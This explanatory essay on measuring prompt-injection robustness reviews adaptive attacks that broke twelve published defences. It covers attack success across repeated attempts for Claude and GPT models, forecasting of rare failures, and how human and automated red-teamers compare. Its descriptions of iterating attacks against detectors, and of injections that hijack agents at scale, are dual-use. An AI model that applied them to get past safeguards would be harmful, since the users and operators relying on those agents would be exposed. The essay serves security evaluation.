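Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. This can give a valid estimate for attacks of that kind, but the next attacker will know about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

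In each of their attacks, the attacker repeatedly tries some text, sees how the defended model reacts and uses the result to write the next version. In one kind of attack, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. In another, a program keeps the most promising texts and has a language model vary them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

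| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the untrusted text from the instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
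| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 percent for the first two defences and 2 percent for MetaSecAlign. A developer who relied on those figures would have underestimated the danger by a factor of at least about 50. The adaptive attackers had many tries at each scenario, so the gap reflects both their repeated attempts and their adaptation to the defence.

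On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while people found at least one working attack for every combination. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test does not prove it secure. The Go experiments had the same limitation, since one adversary's failure did not prove that the next would fail.

Nasr and colleagues chose their attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also gave the search the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. An operator who can limit the number of attempts also needs to know how quickly the risk grows with each attempt.

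### How success grows with the number of attempts

Some developers now publish this in system cards, the documents in which they describe a model's testing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for two later models on a benchmark of indirect injections. The table compares them with the formula.

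| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts k | If attempts were independent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

All three published results are lower than the formula predicts, by more than rounding can explain. Against Opus 4.6, 200 attempts achieved about as much as eight independent ones would have.

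A likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If Opus 4.6 could never be broken in 21.4 percent of scenarios, and each attempt had a 22.6 percent chance of success in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 17.8 percent of the time on average. After 200 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, or about 78.6 percent of the total. Attempts that resemble each other have a similar effect, because they tend to fail together.

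A result below the independent curve is therefore only partly reassuring. It suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attack, but an attacker who can choose the scenario will pick a vulnerable one. In this invented case, an attacker who makes 15 attempts at a vulnerable scenario succeeds 98 percent of the time.

Results above the curve would suggest that later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, as when an attacker learns from failure. If the first attempt has a 1 percent chance and each failure adds one percentage point to the next, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 72 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if the attempts are independent and each has a 1 percent chance. Learning pushes results above the curve and differences in difficulty push them below it, so results close to the curve wouldn't prove that the attempts were independent.

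The design of a test can also rule out one of these departures. If a tester draws each attempt at random from a fixed collection of attacks, no attempt can build on the results of earlier ones. The average over scenarios then can't exceed the formula for any model, because the formula rises less and less steeply as p increases. The resulting curve doesn't show what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

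The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. When Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Adding safeguards to the computer-operating agent reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. A rate measured in one setting therefore can't support a safety case for another, even for the same model.

Operators also need to count attempts across all their users. Limiting each user's attempts does little to stop someone who puts an injection on a popular web page. At 0.2 percent per attempt, an injection read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them on average. An attacker who has tested the injection privately could hijack many more, as in the test set attack.

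### Defences that improved

Newer models resist these attacks better. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and Opus 5 later beat it. The lowest rate among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison was 16.5 percent, for Muse Spark.

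OpenAI's models have improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor.

The failure rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's own test, but only about 3.5-fold per attempt on Gray Swan's attacks. The second figure is inferred from the published results by assuming that attempts were independent. OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red in its own test. Given the experiments with KataGo, one would expect a larger gain against a familiar attacker.

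Astra's gains extended beyond that attacker. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, prompts meant to get harmful help that the model has learned to refuse. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. In a harder test, attackers quite different from those used in training adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

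Training that searches for new attacks has a better record than training on a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only methods that searched for new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI's method is similar. But the Go defenders that trained for nine rounds also faced a changing adversary, and they still lost to a new one.

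Improvement on a fixed set of attacks can also overstate improvement against new ones. After the contest that produced 8,000 successful injections, the organisers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models. A developer can reasonably use these attacks to repair a model, but later tests on the same or similar attacks then partly measure whether the repair worked. Gray Swan has kept running contests, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and new attacks from these contests make a better test.

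### Forecasting rare failures

Even without an attacker, a small test can miss failures that matter at scale. If 10,000 queries produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. At rates within that limit, a billion queries could produce anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses more information from each query. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may produce a harmful answer only some of the time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. If that probability is one in a million, plain sampling would almost always record the query as harmless. The forecasting method instead estimates elicitation probabilities and extrapolates from the highest ones.

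Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the maximum keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the tester can predict, without having seen any harmful answers, that the most dangerous of ten million queries will produce the harmful answer one time in a hundred.

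The forecast adds an assumption about how the extreme values continue to plain i.i.d. sampling, but it still assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. The paper cites earlier work in which the share of benchmark examples that jailbreak a model grew predictably with the number of attempts, which gives some reason to expect regular patterns. The naive forecast, which extrapolates from the single-attempt rate alone, is much less reliable. For Opus 4.6, it would have predicted successful attacks in practically every scenario after 200 attempts, but attacks still failed in about a fifth of them.

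A forecast of the worst query is more relevant to security than an average, because attackers look for the worst query. But the forecast estimates what someone would find by trying ordinary queries at random. An attacker who improves each query based on the last response can find a worse one in fewer tries. The forecast also won't detect a backdoor if no ordinary query comes close to the trigger.

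### Attackers nobody counted

An agent can survive a contest because the entrants weren't good enough to break it. OpenAI set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier injection contest. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human entrants. In at least 71 percent of the scenarios, then, GPT-Red succeeded where people had failed. But people outperformed the automated search in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so a developer can't assume that either kind of attacker is always stronger.

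Developers also decide which tests to publish and how to run them. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0 percent within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0 percent for the same model on a similar benchmark. Different attacks or model settings could explain the difference, and OpenAI reported the worse figure for its own model. But the gap is large enough that small differences between companies' published rates mean little.

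None of these percentages is the probability of a breach in deployment, a point that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's earlier results. Estimating that probability would require knowing how many real attacks occur and how many succeed. Both are hard to count, because attackers who practise on their own copy of an agent leave no record of their failures, and those who succeed have good reason to hide it.

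Gray Swan's latest project comes closer to real use because it tests agents as customers use them, including the safeguards around the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the project, a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, for indirect injections. The entrants are still people who would rather collect a prize than use the attack, and someone planning a theft may save a working attack until after the contest.
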